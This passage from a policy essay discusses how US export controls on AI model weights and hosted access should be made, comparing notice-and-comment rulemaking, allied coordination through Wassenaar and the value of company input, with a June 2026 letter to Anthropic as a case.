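Notice and comment suits some of these rules better than others. BIS refused to delay its 2022 chip rule because Chinese buyers would have stockpiled machines. The risk is greater for a rule requiring a license to publish weights, since a developer could release them during the comment period and nobody could take them back. Officials would need to issue an interim rule with an expiry date and take comments afterwards. Most users of hosted access have nothing to stockpile, though competitors might rush to collect answers for distillation.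 The government therefore had less reason for secrecy in June 2026 than it had with chips, yet it acted through what the Harvard Law Review called "a secret letter issued without warning".

Coordinating controls with allies would weaken the argument that European competitors will take the business. It would not affect China, which does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement and whose developers publish the strongest open models. Coordination is also slow. The United States had proposed changes to the intrusion software controls by March 2016, but Wassenaar members did not accept narrower ones until December 2017.

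### When companies are right

Rules written with little input from companies can also be worse. Security companies found real errors in the 2015 proposal, and CISTEC's comments probably kept ordinary wafer-cleaning machines out of Japan's 2023 controls. If officials had talked to Anthropic before the June 2026 letter, they would probably have learned that the order could keep the company's foreign engineers from fixing the flaw.

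Officials can use this help without accepting every claim or request that comes with it. They can ask for claims that others are able to test. Anthropic's argument that several models could do what Fable 5 had done was useful partly because one of them, Kimi K2.7, came from a company with no interest in helping Anthropic. Officials can also check, as with intrusion software, whether the customers they worried about would still need a license after a requested change. Exempting a nurse in Toronto who asks about drug interactions from a rule on hosted access would correct a mistake, but exempting every customer who promised not to distill the model would also exempt the fake accounts that collect answers for competitors.
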